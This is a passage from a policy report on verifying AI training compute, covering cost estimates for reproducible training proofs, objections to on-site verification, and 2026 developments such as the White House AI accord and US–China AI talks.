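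Repeating a step works only if the chips give exactly the same answer each time. They normally don't, because they add numbers in a slightly different order each time and rounding then changes the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that forcing identical results would add 1.6 to 8.2% to the cost of training, based on a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. Computing the hashes would add another 0.5 to 1.5%. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with a $100 million training budget, they estimate a total of $2 million to $10 million.

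The paper also estimates that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years to design and install special verification chips. These are the paper's own estimates, and nobody has built the full system or measured its cost on a frontier run. The $2–10 million figure excludes the cost of producing proofs when the auditor issues a challenge. The paper lists 13 open research and engineering problems, so 36 months looks optimistic.

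The first version would cover only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It would not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread across several data centres. That rules out every model in the earlier table of newer estimates, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Kimi K3. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave these extensions for later work and argue for starting with pre-training because every later version of a model depends on it. A proof would also cover only the declared run, so the verifier would still have to account for the developer's other chips.

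### Objections to letting a verifier in

Developers' most obvious worry is trade secrets. Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to address this, and an auditor can often work from chip-hours without seeing the model. Sensors are harder to make safe, because detailed readings can reveal more than the verifier needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used a chip's magnetic signals to learn about the structure of the model running on it. They themselves wanted only to classify the work, but a spy might use the same equipment to learn about the model.

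A device inside a data centre also creates a security risk, especially if a rival government helped design it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the devices and strictly limit what they can send out. Another option is to analyse the readings on a small cluster that both sides guard. Either arrangement would take time to negotiate, though states have accepted intrusive checks before. Shavit notes that under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for confidence that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

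Auditing invoices is cheap compared with a $100 million training run, but replacing insecure chips across a large fleet could cost billions of dollars. Restricting verification to very large users would spare small companies and universities, and Shavit's proposal excludes personal computers. Baker and colleagues still warn that verification could hinder innovation or concentrate power, particularly if the same mechanism can shut chips down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

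No single method can reliably classify everything a data centre does. The usual proposal is to combine several, so that anyone who falsified a log would also have to make it match the power readings, the invoices and what staff say. The case for this is strong when the methods fail for different reasons, but weaker when they rely on the same declaration from the developer. Tests that combine the methods at a real site would be more convincing than better results on one chip.

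### Pacing, the White House accord and the US–China dialogue

Verification has become more pressing as developers and researchers discuss slowing AI development. A July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and a September essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei both took their names from the idea. Neither requires anyone to limit or report training compute. But a company or country that agrees to slow down will want to know whether its competitors have done the same, which is why Baker and colleagues consider verification potentially crucial to such agreements.

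Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, specialists from outside organisations who work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Embedded evaluators could be very useful for checking training compute, because someone with daily access could compare logs with invoices and ask staff about discrepancies. Their usefulness depends on which records the company lets them see, and a promise to admit evaluators does not by itself guarantee that they will be allowed to count FLOP.

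The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes an external auditor. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls on its models are working. Those controls concern capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unauthorised access to computer systems. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

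CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The milestones the White House announced do not mention training compute. An auditor might still look at computing records to see whether a company's controls cover all of its models, but the announced terms do not require this.

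A government report could add to these plans. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal "Super Intelligence Force", announced on 4 October, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about early February 2027.

The talks between the United States and China are even further from checking training compute. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as expecting the next exchange no later than November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation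 and competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. These commitments do not concern the size of training runs, and it is unclear whether the dialogue held its planned November exchange.

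Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Enforcing the restriction would presumably require cloud companies to know who is renting their chips, information that ChinaTalk asked for and could not get. American officials might therefore learn more about Chinese companies' computing power from their own export rules than from the dialogue.

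Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for reporting incidents. One of them, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then need to agree on which incidents to share with each other. An agreement on training compute would probably need similar groundwork, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law.
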